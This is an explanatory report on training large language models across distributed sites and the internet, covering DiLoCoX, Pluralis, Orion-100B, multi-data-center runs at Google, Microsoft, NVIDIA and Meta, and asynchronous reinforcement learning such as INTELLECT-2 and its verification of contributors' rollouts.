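The largest model cited in this context has 107 billion weights, but nobody fully trained it. Qi, Zhu and colleagues at China Mobile and Zero Gravity Labs (*DiLoCoX*, 2025) trained it for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with only about 100 million words. They used 20 servers with eight GPUs each and limited the servers' connections to 1 Gbps with software to imitate distant sites. The run tested speed and early learning but did not produce a usable language model.

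The loss after 4,000 steps was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary data parallelism, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 67 instead of 49. The relative gap in loss, almost 8%, is several times what Charles and colleagues measured for eight DiLoCo replicas, though Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible. Even the data-parallel model was barely trained, and its loss was only a little lower than the 4.06 of a 1.3-billion-weight model in the same study.

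The best-known claim is that DiLoCoX is 357 times faster than data parallelism. Over slow connections, DiLoCoX processed 3,728 tokens per second and data parallelism processed 10.4. The paper's conclusion presents this as a comparison with "a centralized cluster", but such a cluster would have had much faster links. At 3,728 tokens per second, processing a trillion tokens would take eight and a half years. The GPUs ran at about 5% of their peak speed, so the slow connections may not have been the only problem.

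DiLoCoX shows that software can combine pipeline parallelism with infrequent synchronization for a model with 107 billion weights, but not that anyone has trained a good model of that size over the internet.

### Splitting the model between machines

Every participant in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B held a whole replica of the model, so each needed eight expensive GPUs. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the rent for a Covenant-72B server at about $50 per hour. With pipeline parallelism over the internet, each machine instead holds only a few layers, so a home computer can contribute to a model far too large for its memory.

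This puts much more load on the connections, since machines have to pass on intermediate results many times in every step. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, gives the example of a 7.5-billion-weight model with 32 layers. For a text of 4,096 tokens, each layer produces 67 megabytes of results, which take about 5 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. If every layer is on a different machine, one forward pass takes almost 3 minutes.

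Sending data between layers slows larger models down less. For every token, each layer passes on a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. But the layer's computing grows with the square of the width, because its weight matrices get both taller and wider. Epoch AI explains that SWARM, a method from 2023, relies on this "square-cube law". If a layer takes 1 second to compute and its output takes 10 seconds to send, a layer ten times as wide takes 100 seconds for each. Data parallelism has no such advantage, because the gradients grow as fast as the computing per token.

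Pluralis Research reduces the traffic further with a design called Protocol Models. It restricts the weights so that each layer's results lie in a small part of the space they could occupy, and machines send only coordinates within that part. Similarly, two numbers are enough to locate a point on the floor of a three-dimensional room. In Snewin's example, this makes the data about 100 times smaller and cuts the time to send it from 5 seconds to 0.05.

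Pluralis tested the system in a public run with a model of 7.5 billion weights. Over more than three weeks, 303 participants trained it on 36 billion tokens using more than 1,700 consumer GPUs, many with connections slower than 100 megabits per second. Snewin reports that the loss fell to 2.75, in line with that of a centrally trained model. Machines constantly joined and left, and in some rounds a machine averaged its gradients with only 10% of the others holding the same layers. The software accepted these partial averages and corrected the resulting differences every few steps.

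However, the whole run used only about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Three H100s at 30% of their peak speed could have done this in the same time. Most of the 1,700 GPUs were probably not active for long, but the run still shows that many participants can provide little total compute.

Orion-100B, from around the middle of 2026, trained a much larger model on 48 rented A100 GPUs in five US data centers. It split the model's 100 billion weights into a pipeline with 16 stages and ran three replicas of the pipeline. The median speeds were 856 megabits per second for uploads and 1,322 for downloads. The GPUs trained for about 100 minutes and then took 22 minutes to synchronize, so they were training 82% of the time. Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos ran the experiment, reports that training was about 65% as fast as it would have been inside one data center. This figure seems to leave out the time spent synchronizing,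 and including it would lower the figure to about 53%.

Orion-100B was also only a test of the system. Macrocosmos stopped it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. A model of this size would normally need about 2 trillion tokens, which would take seven years at the reported speed of 9,000 tokens per second. More replicas would shorten this, but the experiment does not show how good a finished model would be.

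*You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, a 2026 opinion piece in Fair Observer, mentions another Pluralis run, in June 2026, with an 8-billion-weight model on thousands of different GPUs. The measured results don't support its claim that every major objection to this kind of training has now been overcome, and Snewin himself writes that decentralized training has "a long way to go" before it is competitive.

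The alliance would rarely benefit from splitting a model across sites, since each site can easily hold a replica. Splitting might help bring in universities or small companies that own only a few GPUs, but they would add very little to 200,000 chips.

### A model shared by three national laboratories

A prototype by three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, involved the government and secret data, neither of which was part of the runs above. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, which reprints Sandia's account, explains that each laboratory has specialized data that it can't easily share with the others. Commercial language models often answer questions about the laboratories' work poorly because they weren't trained on this data.

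The laboratories therefore used federated learning, the approach from which DiLoCo developed. Each trained the model on its own data and sent only the weights to the others. Software averaged the three versions and returned the result for the next phase. A memorandum of understanding between the laboratories set the rules for handling data and transferring weights.

The prototype shows that separate institutions with sensitive data can agree to train one model, which was one of the alliance's main difficulties. But the three laboratories all work for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which paid for the project. Independent governments would find it much harder to agree. Sharing weights also doesn't fully protect the data, since a model can memorize parts of its training data. The researchers are still working on preventing this.

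The technical achievement is hard to judge because Sandia's account gives no model size, number of tokens, link speed or test results. It says the training software ran well on Livermore's El Capitan, the world's fastest supercomputer, but not how much of that machine the joint model used. The run across LUMI, Frontier and Snellius used a very small model, so the laboratories' model may well have been small too.

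### The gap to frontier runs

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models, such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not change this much. The table shows how long a single one of the alliance's sites would need for the compute in each run, if its 10,000 chips were H100s at 30% of their peak speed:

| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Time for one site |
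|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 6 hours |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 27 hours |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 44 hours |
| Pluralis public run | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | 9 minutes |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 4 minutes |

But according to Epoch AI, the compute used in internet training runs grew about 600,000-fold from 2020 to 2025, or about 20-fold per year, while frontier training compute grew about 5-fold per year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

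Growth appears to have slowed in the most recent runs. Compute rose eightfold in the roughly 16 months between the end of INTELLECT-1 and the paper on Covenant-72B, a rate of slightly less than 5 times per year. At 20 times per year, it would have risen more than fiftyfold. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but if they are representative, internet training is no longer gaining on the frontier.

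Epoch AI also doubts that the fast growth can last, mainly because the organizers would have to find so many chips. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, and the largest single site had less than 2% of them, so in principle there is plenty of compute elsewhere. But a network as large as Folding@home at its peak could only do a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion worth, could reach 3 × 10^27. Epoch AI concludes that internet training is unlikely to catch up this decade.

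The alliance already has the chips, so this limit matters less to it. The high shares of time spent computing are a less reliable guide for the alliance, because they partly result from how little computing power each participant had. In Covenant-72B, a server needed 20 minutes to process its 11.8 million tokens per round, so a 70-second exchange hardly mattered. A site with 10,000 H100s would process the same text in less than 2 seconds, then wait 70 seconds for the exchange, so its chips would be idle about 98% of the time. To keep them busy, the alliance would have to process far more text between exchanges, overlap the exchanges with training, or install much faster lines than any of these projects used.

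## What frontier developers do across data centers

The large developers have the fast network links and big clusters that training runs over the internet lack, and several of them have trained a model in more than one data center. They publish much less about it than the organizers of internet runs do. Most of the evidence is the companies' own statements, plus a few measurements that no outsider has checked. "Multiple data centers" can also mean neighbouring buildings on one campus.

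### Google

According to *Gemini* (2023), Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its original Gemini models, on TPUv4 chips in several data centers. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said the data centers were at multiple sites, with several clusters at each. The chips were grouped into "SuperPods" of 4,096. Google split the model among the chips within each SuperPod and used data parallelism between SuperPods, so the traffic between data centers was mainly gradients. All SuperPods synchronized at every step, and Google's network was fast enough for this.

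Google used the same approach for Gemini 2.5, with pods of 8,960 newer chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports several hardware failures per hour. Training was elastic, so it continued at about 97% of full speed while the affected chips recovered, instead of stopping for ten minutes or more.

The reported efficiency is high. Gemini Ultra had a goodput of 97%, and in the Gemini 2.5 run the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) treats these as similar measures, but they seem to differ slightly. The 2023 definition of goodput counts only useful new steps, and about 4.5% of the steps for Gemini 2.5 were repeats. Excluding those repeats would lower the Gemini 2.5 figure to about 89%.

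Neither figure shows how much the distance between data centers slowed training. If late gradients make every step 10% longer, goodput doesn't change, because the steps are still useful. Google attributes all the lost time in the Gemini 2.5 run to failures, so either the gradient transfers overlapped entirely with computation, or Google counts waiting within a step as computing.

In April 2026, Google announced a network called Virgo. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, write that it can link 134,000 chips, with 47 petabits per second between the two halves of the network. That bandwidth is within a single data center, and is almost eight times the capacity of each long-distance link in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. For very large runs, traffic between sites uses an older network, Jupiter, and Google doesn't say how much of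 that traffic Jupiter can carry.

*What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) claims that Google can combine more than a million chips at several sites into one training cluster. At 134,000 chips per Virgo network, this would take at least eight networks. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) promises "near-linear scaling" up to a million chips. Google has not reported a training run of this size, so these are claims about what the equipment could do.

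### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI has disclosed very little. Amin Tootoonchian, GPT-4.5's chief system architect, said in a discussion with other team members that no single cluster had enough compute for the model and that "We had to go to multicluster training". Those clusters could have been at one site. A paper on power supply that OpenAI staff co-wrote mentions large jobs that occupy "multiple datacenters in the same grid", but it doesn't link this to GPT-4.5. Tootoonchian also said that the system was at the edge of what the team could keep running, and that the next tenfold increase would require better fault tolerance.

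Microsoft, which provides computing to OpenAI, has disclosed much more about its buildings than about what runs in them. It has connected a site in Wisconsin to one near Atlanta that began operating in October 2025. Both belong to its Fairwater family, and Microsoft designed each to hold hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA GPUs on a single network. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* gives the distance between them as roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres), so a signal needs at least 5.6 milliseconds each way.

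A dedicated network, the AI WAN (wide area network), connects the sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives its length as 120,000 miles of fibre, some new and some bought years ago. Such figures usually count each strand in a cable separately. If all the fibre ran between the two sites, it would make about 170 strands, but the network also reaches other places.

Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the AI WAN supports up to 400 Tbps. If all of that bandwidth were available between the two sites, they could train a model of about 5 trillion weights, synchronizing fully at every step, with a 5% delay on four-second steps. Microsoft says it designed the network for models with "hundreds of trillions" of weights. For 100 trillion weights, each exchange would take four seconds at 400 Tbps, the same time as the step itself. Such a run would need more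 bandwidth, longer steps or less frequent synchronization.

Microsoft has not named a model that it trained across both sites, and it gives no efficiency figure. It describes a network of sites working on "one complex job", but Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also explains that training now includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and that the network lets the company allocate this work flexibly. The sites could therefore contribute to the same model without sharing a pre-training run.

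### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 kilometres

NVIDIA has published the only direct comparison between one site and two among these cases. It trained its 340-billion-weight model, Nemotron-4 340B, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then again with half of the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. The GPUs ran at 51% of their peak speed with one site and 49% with two, so the distance slowed training by about 4%.

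The sites exchanged gradients in three stages:

1. Within each site, the chips add up their gradients. Each chip ends up with the site's total for one slice of the model.
2. Each chip exchanges its slice with a counterpart at the other site, and they add the two together.
3. Within each site, the chips share the finished slices.

The long-distance link therefore carries one set of gradients per site, however many replicas the site holds. NVIDIA's software also sends the gradients in chunks while the chips are still computing. This hid most of the delay, even though a signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice the minimum for this distance.

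The test probably needed little bandwidth, because it used few chips for such a large model. NVIDIA doesn't give the line's capacity, the batch size or the type of GPU. If the GPUs were H100s and the batch was 8 million tokens, each step took about 11 seconds, and a 500 Gbps line could send the 5.4 terabits of gradients in that time. With 100,000 GPUs and the same batch, a step would take a third of a second and the line would have to carry 16 Tbps. NVIDIA also doesn't say how long the run lasted, so the test gives little evidence about months of operation.

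### Meta's runs across buildings

Meta has trained models across several buildings, but apparently not yet across distant regions. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and Harvard, describes how the company went from 16,000 GPUs in one building for Llama 3 to more than 100,000 in several buildings for Llama 4.

As with Llama 3, data parallelism is the outermost level. It runs between buildings, while pipeline parallelism runs between the zones of a building. About 11% of all traffic crosses between buildings, over links that can carry only a third to an eighth of what the chips could send at full speed. Li and colleagues don't give the exact distances, but their description of the links suggests about 10 kilometres. They report high GPU utilization but give no figure.

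Neither Anthropic nor xAI appears to have published comparable details about training across sites. xAI is better known for concentrating its chips in one cluster, Colossus.

| Case | Distance | Capacity of long links | Main traffic on them | Reported efficiency | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Gradients | 97% goodput | Google's statement and measurement |
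| Gemini 2.5 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Gradients | 93.4% of time computing | Google's statement and measurement |
| Google's million-chip cluster | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | "Near-linear" | Google's claim, no reported run |
| GPT-4.5 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | OpenAI's statement |
| Fairwater | About 1,100 km | Up to 400 Tbps for the network | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Microsoft's statements; distance from the press |
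| Nemotron-4 340B | About 1,000 km | Undisclosed | Gradients | 96% of single-site speed | NVIDIA's measurement |
| Llama 4 | Perhaps 10 km | 1/3 to 1/8 of full speed | Gradients and weights | "High" | Meta's statement; distance inferred |

### Which traffic should cross the long link?

All known cases with disclosed traffic use data parallelism between data centers. Li and colleagues tested whether pipeline parallelism, with the first layers of the model in one building and the rest in another, would be better.

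Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each layer passes on 10,000 numbers per token. With data parallelism, each of two sites sends 100 billion gradients per step. With a pipeline that crosses the link once, a batch of 10 million tokens sends 100 billion intermediate results forward and as many gradients back, so each site also sends 100 billion numbers. Doubling the batch doubles the pipeline traffic but doesn't change the data-parallel traffic. If the model becomes a mixture of experts with ten times as many weights and layers of the same width, data-parallel traffic grows tenfold and pipeline traffic stays the same.

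The experiments fit this. With a 17-billion-weight model on 64 GPUs, the two arrangements performed similarly as long as the links between the simulated buildings had at least a quarter of full bandwidth. At a sixteenth of full bandwidth, data parallelism was 28% faster than the pipeline, but the pipeline became the faster of the two when Li and colleagues cut the batch size by more than half. For a 40-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, the pipeline was 49% faster than data parallelism at a sixteenth of full bandwidth.

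In a simulation of a 100,000-GPU run with an ordinary model, pipeline parallelism was up to 6.6% slower than data parallelism. The choice is harder for mixture-of-experts models. Google used data parallelism between data centers to train Gemini 2.5, a mixture-of-experts model, but it presumably had very good links. A developer with weaker links might do better with a pipeline.

The order in which a pipeline assigns layers to buildings also matters because it determines how many times data crosses the link between them. Meta's usual schedule alternates between the two buildings. If a model has four blocks of layers, building A gets the first and third and building B the second and fourth, so data crosses the link three times on the way through. Another schedule gives A the first and fourth and B the middle two, so data crosses only twice. This schedule has more computing overhead, so it was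 faster only when the links had less than about an eighth of full bandwidth.

For data parallelism, Li and colleagues tried adding up gradients within each building first, much as NVIDIA did. This made training steps about 7% faster at a sixteenth of full bandwidth. At higher bandwidths, steps were slightly slower because the method uses more memory, which leaves room to process less text at a time.

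### Delay and lost data

Li and colleagues also simulated longer distances for the 100,000-GPU run. When they raised the delay on each link from 50 microseconds to a millisecond, equivalent to about 200 kilometres of fibre, each step took 7% longer with data parallelism and 10% longer with a pipeline.

The same increase in delay did far more harm when the simulated network lost one data packet in 5,000, making steps 30% longer with data parallelism and 93% longer with a pipeline. In the simulation, the sender has to resend everything from the lost packet onwards, and it takes a full round trip to find out that a packet is missing. Meta loses packets more than 20 times as often between regions as within a building.

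NVIDIA lost only 4% over a much longer distance, probably because its run had far fewer chips and longer steps. A frontier run over 1,000 kilometres would likely need more careful engineering than NVIDIA's result suggests.

### The 64.62% speed-up

ScaleAcross Explorer itself is a program that searches for the fastest way to run a job across buildings. It takes a description of the model, the batch and the clusters, estimates the length of a step for many possible arrangements, and returns the best one. Li and colleagues compared its choices with Meta's production settings:

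| Test | GPUs | Reduction in step time |
|---|---|---|
| 17-billion-weight ordinary model, research cluster with throttled links | 64 | 0.12% to 64.62% |
| 40-billion-weight mixture of experts, two clusters 10 km apart | 128 | 8.93% to 54.39% |
| Production run, simulated | 100,000 | 1.04% to 8.10% |

Reducing training time by 64.62% makes training 2.83 times as fast. But this was the best result on a small cluster, with heavily restricted links and a small batch. Much of the gain came from replacing data parallelism with a pipeline, which suited those conditions better. With unrestricted links, the gain was only 0.12%.

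For the simulated production run, Meta's engineers had already chosen the best kind of parallelism to use between buildings. The program improved on their setup by 1 to 8%, mostly by shortening the pipelines inside each building. This range is a better guide to what an experienced developer would gain. An alliance with slow network links and settings copied from a single-site run might gain much more.

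The program is limited to methods that are mathematically equivalent to training on one cluster. Li and colleagues say they will consider methods like DiLoCo once these are "production ready", so Meta apparently did not think they were ready in May 2026.

### Why developers still build large campuses

Developers are paying for long-distance networks while also building ever larger single sites. Microsoft's Fairwater buildings have two storeys to shorten the cables between racks, and the company advertises "multi-gigawatt campuses". Google calls the idea behind Virgo "campus-as-a-computer". These efforts to pack chips together suggest that distance still matters.

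Electricity explains much of the dispersal. Koley and Singh write that electrical power is far harder to move than data, so Google puts data centers near energy sources and distributes work between them. Microsoft gives land and power as its reasons for building so far from Wisconsin. At some size, a developer runs out of power in one place. Li and colleagues claim that this happens before a single location can support hundreds of thousands of synchronized GPUs, but the designs of Fairwater and Virgo suggest that this is too pessimistic.

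Up to that size, one campus is simpler to run and, as Epoch AI points out, lets the developer adopt methods that need heavy communication.

Large campuses also make multi-site training easier. When each site adds up its own gradients first, the traffic between sites depends on the size of the model and the number of sites, not on how many chips each site has. Two sites with 100,000 chips each need one long line, while twenty sites with 10,000 each need a ring of twenty lines, each with about the same capacity as that one. Investing in large campuses is therefore compatible with investing in lines between them. Developers seem to want the largest campuses they can power, joined by a few high-capacity lines.

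The networks have other uses, which makes them weaker evidence of multi-site training. Google's long-distance traffic grew tenfold from 2020 to 2025, but that figure covers all its services. Companies also need the networks to move training data and to answer users' requests wherever they have free chips. Much of this fibre would probably be worth its cost even if no model ever trained across two sites.

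### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can't tell how common multi-site training is among the newest models. Google's 2025 account is the most detailed for a flagship model, but it leaves out the number of pods, the distances and the size of the model. Some developers may also already use infrequent synchronization for large runs without disclosing it. Google has published a test of Decoupled DiLoCo across four regions, but with a model of only 12 billion weights.

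The available statements are probably biased towards success, because Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA sell the systems they describe and have little reason to publish a failed run. The most useful unpublished figure is how long a step takes with and without the second site, as in NVIDIA's test, for a run with 100,000 chips or more.

### What the known cases have in common

In each case, one company directed the whole run. NVIDIA rented its two sites, but both came from a single provider, Oracle. Where the machines are known, they were also very similar across sites. Google used identical pods, NVIDIA put 1,536 GPUs at each site, and the two Fairwater sites share a design. Microsoft says its network can also join different generations of supercomputers, but it hasn't described such a run. Li and colleagues list support for mixed hardware as future work.

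The developers also relied on existing networks and long preparation. Google already had a large private network in 2023, and Microsoft could use fibre it had bought years before. OpenAI's team carried out several very large trial runs before GPT-4.5, and Meta built a testbed with spools of up to 500 kilometres of fibre to study distances it had not yet used in production.

The alliance with twenty sites starts with none of these advantages. It could buy similar machines and reserve lines in advance, and its engineers could practise together. Giving one team authority over all the sites would be harder, because the members would have to agree to it before anyone knew what the crisis would be.

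## Reinforcement learning and sampling across many sites

Pre-training is hard to spread over several sites because the replicas must keep exchanging updates. Running a trained model is much easier to divide. To answer a request, a model needs its weights and the text of that request, but nothing from any other request. Two sites that each hold a copy of the weights can therefore serve different users without communicating. Sites can also independently generate answers for sampling, in which a model produces many answers to one question and a person or program picks the best.

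Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, saw this when it built a later model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard software for running a model on many servers soon stopped getting faster as the team added more. The team then ran each server independently and handed out requests in turn, and the number of answers grew in proportion to the number of servers. More copies of a model don't make any single answer faster, though, because each token depends on the ones before it.

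The main limit is that each copy needs enough closely linked chips to hold the model. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up 1,000 GB, or the memory of 13 H100s. A copy would probably need two servers with a total of 16 H100s, since the chips must also store data about the text they are processing. A site with 10,000 H100s could hold 625 copies, and the alliance's twenty sites could hold 12,500.

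Splitting one copy of a model between sites is possible but slow. If half of the layers are 1,000 kilometres away, every token needs a round trip of at least 10 milliseconds, so each answer can be generated at no more than 100 tokens per second. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect nevertheless split models between machines on the internet in SYNTHETIC-2, a project to generate training data.

### Sending out the weights

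Before a site can run a model, it has to receive the weights. A trillion weights at 8 bits each come to 8 terabits, which take 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to send at 10 Gbps. If one site sent them to the other nineteen in turn over a single line of this speed, the last would wait more than four hours. If each site instead forwarded the pieces as they arrived, all the sites could have the model in little more than 13 minutes.

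This delay hardly matters for a model that stays the same for weeks. But in reinforcement learning, the weights change every few minutes, and the sites have to receive the new version each time.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pre-training and teaches a model to solve tasks by trial and error. It repeats four steps:

1. Generate. Copies of the model attempt a set of tasks, usually several times each. Each attempt is called a rollout.
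2. Score. A program grades the rollouts, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution or by running tests on the code that the model wrote.
3. Update. The training chips change the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. Send. The training chips send the new weights to all the copies.

In a common method called GRPO, a rollout's value depends on how it compares with other attempts at the same task. Suppose correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25, so in the simplest version each correct answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

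The first two steps can be spread over many sites because the rollouts don't depend on one another. The third is ordinary training, which requires exchanging gradients, so it normally stays in one cluster. At four bytes per token, 4,096 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each come to about 160 megabytes. The 16-bit weights of a 32-billion-parameter model are almost 400 times as large, so nearly all the traffic between sites comes from the fourth step.

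Generation should also take more GPU-hours than the updates, according to Epoch AI, even though an update needs more arithmetic per token. The chips can process all the tokens of a finished text at once during an update, but they generate text one token at a time and spend much of that time reading weights from memory.

### Asynchronous training and staleness

If the four steps run one after another, the generating chips sit idle during each update and transfer. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep generating with the old weights until the new ones arrive. The training chips then train on rollouts from a model a few updates old. This lag is called staleness.

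Staleness can harm learning because the rollouts no longer reflect what the current model would do. They may include mistakes it no longer makes or omit new ones. To correct for this, developers compare how likely each token is under the new and old weights. If the old model chose a token with a probability of 10% and the new one would choose it with a probability of 2%, the ratio is 0.2. Senghaas and colleagues ignored tokens with a ratio below 0.5 or above 5. Older weights tend to put more tokens outside this range, which wastes the computation used to generate them.

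The evidence on how much staleness is acceptable is mixed. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with delays of up to four steps, and its rewards rose as quickly as in synchronous training. Senghaas and colleagues saw rewards collapse at a delay of eight steps with one training algorithm but not with another. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) reports that some methods tolerate little lag, including distillation, in which a model learns by having a stronger one judge its current output. Whether training tolerates a delay probably depends more on the algorithm than on the number of steps.

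Developers can also reduce staleness by replacing the weights in the middle of a rollout, so that the later tokens come from a newer model. For INTELLECT-3, this also meant that servers didn't have to wait for the longest rollouts to finish before an update. Without these mid-rollout updates, each step took more than twice as long.

### INTELLECT-2

In 2025, Prime Intellect used asynchronous reinforcement learning to train a model over the internet. It started from QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion weights that was already good at reasoning, and trained it further on 285,000 mathematics and programming tasks. One trusted cluster updated the weights, while anyone could contribute machines to generate rollouts. According to Epoch AI, over 800 machines contributed. The experiments lasted two weeks.

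In each step, the contributors produced 16 answers to each of 256 tasks. The cluster then made eight updates and sent out the new weights through relay servers. Sending 62 GB to all the contributors took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. To avoid waiting for the transfer, the cluster trained on answers produced with weights that were two steps, or about 16 updates, old.

Jaghouar and colleagues carried out two main runs, one with shorter answers and one with longer ones. In the first, a full batch of checked rollouts was ready 22 minutes after the contributors received the weights, and training on a batch also took about 22 minutes. In the second, the batch was ready after 29 minutes and training took 21. The paper reports almost no idle time in either run, but the training GPUs in the second may have waited about eight minutes per step unless work on successive batches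 overlapped.

The contributors performed about 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster, partly because the team discarded every task on which all 16 answers got the same score and kept generating until the batch was full. The extra generation suited a project with many contributors and only one training cluster.

Because strangers generated the rollouts, the team had to check that they had really used the right model:

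- Fingerprints. For every 32 tokens, a contributor's machine stored a short code computed from the model's internal numbers. A trusted validator ran a sample of the finished texts through the model and compared the codes. This was up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator could process all the tokens at once. Making the codes slowed the contributors by only about 1%.
- Token probabilities. A cheater could write the text with a smaller model and run it through the large one only to get the right codes. Many of the tokens would then be unlikely according to the large model, so the validator looked for such patterns.
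- Fixed tasks. A formula based on the contributor's address and the step number determined the tasks, so nobody could pick easy ones.
- Endings. A text had to reach the maximum length or end at a point where the model gave stopping a probability of more than 10%. Otherwise, contributors could have saved work by cutting answers short.

Contributors whose work failed a check paid a penalty and had to leave the network. Checking typically took less than a minute. An alliance that trusts its members could use fewer checks, though some would still be useful in case an attacker took over a site.

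The model improved only slightly:

| Test | INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.8 | 76.6 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 66.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.8 | 66.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.5 | 83.4 |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one problem. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gain to QwQ-32B's extensive earlier reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. They also wanted the model to keep to a requested answer length, but it did not learn this in the time available. INTELLECT-2 shows that the loop can run over ordinary internet connections with little waiting. It provides less evidence about how well a model learns this way, because there was no run of the same size in a single data center for comparison.

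### Why Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 in one place

INTELLECT-3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion weights. Prime Intellect trained it in late 2025 on a single cluster of 512 H200 GPUs, a version of the H100 with more memory. Senghaas and colleagues don't explain why they gave up the dispersed approach, but their description suggests some reasons.

Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on many worked examples. This stage exchanges gradients at every step, much like pre-training, and its first part used all 512 GPUs. They say they chose a 400 Gbps network because the slowest gradient exchanges limit training speed. Once they had rented such a cluster for two months, using it for the rollouts too was simpler than recruiting and checking hundreds of contributors.

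Slow connections probably did not force the decision. At 16 bits, the weights total 212 GB and would take about 48 minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's speed. A reinforcement learning step took about 25 minutes, so the transfer would have made the rollouts about two steps older. Senghaas and colleagues allowed rollouts to be up to eight steps old. They also note that their software can generate rollouts in several clusters at once.

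### Measurements from 2026

Later work makes the transfers between sites far smaller. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weights sent to the generating chips don't change from one update to the next. The training chips store the weights precisely, but the generating chips use a 16-bit format that can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.01, the smallest change it can represent is about 0.00004. A typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so it takes about 13 updates in the same direction to change the 16-bit value.

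A site can therefore send only the changed values, and the receiving site ends up with exactly the same model as it would from a full transfer. For a model with 7 billion weights, this reduced each transfer from 14 GB to 140 MB. If the sites exchange weights every 50 seconds, Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that keeping the GPUs busy 90% of the time takes 0.2 Gbps, compared with 20 Gbps for full transfers. Pre-training benefits much less from this method because its updates are usually about 100 times larger.

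Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, tested the same idea with GPUs in up to four regions of North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific, connected at 1 to 10 Gbps. At 1 Gbps, sending all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model takes 128 seconds, while generating a batch takes 45 seconds. Sending only the changes cut the volume of data by a factor of 79, and training ran within 9% of the speed of a single data center with a fast network. The models had only 4 to 14 billion weights, but a similarly small share of weights, 1.85%, changed after a step in a 72-billion-weight model.

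Each site also needs to receive the weights only once. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test with training in one data center and generation in another. At first, every generating GPU waited 7.8 seconds for new weights during a 68-second step. When one copy of the model fetched the weights and passed them on within its data center, only the two GPUs holding that copy waited, for 2.5 seconds.

At 16 bits per weight, a hundredfold reduction would shrink each update of a trillion-weight model to 160 gigabits, which a 10 Gbps line can carry in 16 seconds. Even a full transfer at 8 bits per weight would take 13 minutes, about half the length of INTELLECT-3's steps. The alliance could therefore use ordinary lines for rollouts, but it would need to trust all twenty sites with the current model.

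Cursor, a company that makes programming software, has already trained a model of this size across regions. It built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning as "highly asynchronous", with separate machines for training and generation. Ruan and colleagues write that the job used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four, because no single region had room for everything. The ordinary processors ran hundreds of thousands of simulated workspaces where the model attempted programming tasks. The job kept running when some of the generation or workspace services failed.

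Even the updates may not need to stay at one site. Miahi and Belilovsky used DiLoCo to split them among several training clusters. They sent only the changes that would be visible in the 16-bit weights, and matched ordinary DiLoCo on four models while using up to 17 times less communication. They believe this is the first demonstration that DiLoCo works for reinforcement learning of language models. The models were small and all the tasks were mathematical, so it is too early to rely on this method for a frontier model.

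### How much of a developer's compute can be scattered

The value of dispersed sites for building models depends on how much of the work is pre-training. No frontier developer appears to have published how it divides its compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and data generation, but estimates exist for some broader categories.

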